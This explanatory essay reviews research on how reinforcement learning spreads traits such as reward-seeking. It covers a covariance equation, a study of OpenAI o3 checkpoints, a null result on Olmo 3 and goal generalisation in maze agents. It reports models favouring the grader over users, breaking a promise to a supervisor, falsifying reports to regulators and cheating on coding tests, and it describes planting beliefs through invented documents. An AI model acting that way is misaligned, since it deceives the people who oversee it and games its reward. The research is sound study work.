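For a language model, w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability.

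Suppose a model gives four answers equally often. Two mention the grader and both are right. Of the two that don't, one is right and one is wrong. If training makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, the three right answers rise from 1/4 to 1/3 each, so w, the ratio of new to old probability, is 4/3 for them and 0 for the wrong one. The share of answers that mention the grader rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The covariance between w and mentioning the grader is (4/3 + 4/3)/4 − 1/2 = 1/6, which equals that increase. Mentions of the grader become more common because they occur more often in right answers, even if they didn't help make any answer right.

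*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models. The reward depended on a hidden measure of answer quality, and the researchers varied how strongly a trait correlated with that quality and how common the trait was at the start. Positively correlated traits spread and negatively correlated ones declined, and the equation's predictions closely matched the measured curves. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread, however strong the correlation.

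Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduces a related framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare explanations they had previously discussed only in words. The team verified the framework on different models and reinforcement learning setups.

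Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Variety might favour strategies that work across environments even if the total amount of training stays the same. Suppose researchers divide 10,000 practice attempts equally among environments. With 10 environments, each local skill gets 1,000 attempts, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. A strategy that works everywhere can be practised in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. To measure how strong this effect is in a large model, researchers would have to compare training runs that use the same computing power but differ in variety, because an equation can track traits accurately within one run without showing the strength of the effect.

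### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

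Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. According to these documents, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks, while users prefer double ones. A second copy was trained on documents that reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that mentioned neither the grader nor the preferences. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly rewards, the model is prioritizing the grader over users.

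The documents had to give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences, because in early trials with only one preference, models often assumed that everyone else shared it. The researchers also kept the preference out of the prompt, since a capable model might recognize a test and answer accordingly.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The documents covered three choices of coding style and set four authorities against one another in six pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Covering both directions of each preference took 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 trained copies per checkpoint.

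On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more when it conflicted with any of the other three authorities. Results for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so better absorption of documents alone doesn't explain the rise. The rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

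| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Believing that finishing earned reward therefore changed its behavior little, while believing that honesty earned reward made it keep the promise. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

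Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that other researchers had trained until they cheated on coding tests. On one style choice, the trained version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points in the trained version and 2 in the unmodified one.

The evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on one kind of task and not on another. The study also didn't vary the number of environments, so it can't confirm the prediction about varied training.

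### No effect in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on these checkpoints and did not find the effect.

There are at least two explanations. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, which would mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce it. Or the method may not have worked on this model. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before they got reliable results, and they warned that this makes a negative result on a new model hard to interpret.

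### Preferences that training didn't require

A lasting tendency to seek reward would be a goal of the controller's own, but its goals would also have to fit together. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether preferences fit together in much simpler agents. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with another goal. Then they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

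Training had never required the agents to rank these objects. They could have preferred a cross to a ring, a ring to a diamond and a diamond to a cross. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and the first over the third 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

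Values from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agent learned to value that feature more and the new shape less. Reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

Training on one goal at a time can leave an agent with a fairly consistent ranking of objects, including ones it has never seen. This gives some support to the fifth premise. But an agent drawn to crosses and, more weakly, to red would produce such a ranking without comparing any outcomes. These agents also had only one kind of task.

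### Strategies that transfer without being goals

The theories about varied training predict which strategies will spread, but not whether those strategies are goals. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably also carries over well from one environment to another. Function composition and ridge regression probably do too. A model could learn all three from varied training and use them for whatever a user asks.

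Even a tendency that researchers call a motivation may be very limited. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which sets out the general idea behind the toy model, gives the example of a motivation to close an open bracket. The term helps researchers predict what a model will do, but it doesn't imply a coherent long-term goal.

Another commenter on *Physics of RL* distinguishes thinking about the reward from planning ahead. A system might by chance interfere slightly with its own reward and receive more reward as a result. Training would then strengthen the behaviour step by step, even though the system never planned it.

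Changing the consequences can help separate these cases. A model that adds two numbers should get the same answer whatever it believes about its grader. The late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, so on that task it was goal-directed in the sense used here. Whether it had a standing objective depends on how widely it behaved this way. A model could do what the grader rewards when it writes code and what the user asks in ordinary conversation. Reward-seeking would then be one of the specialists.
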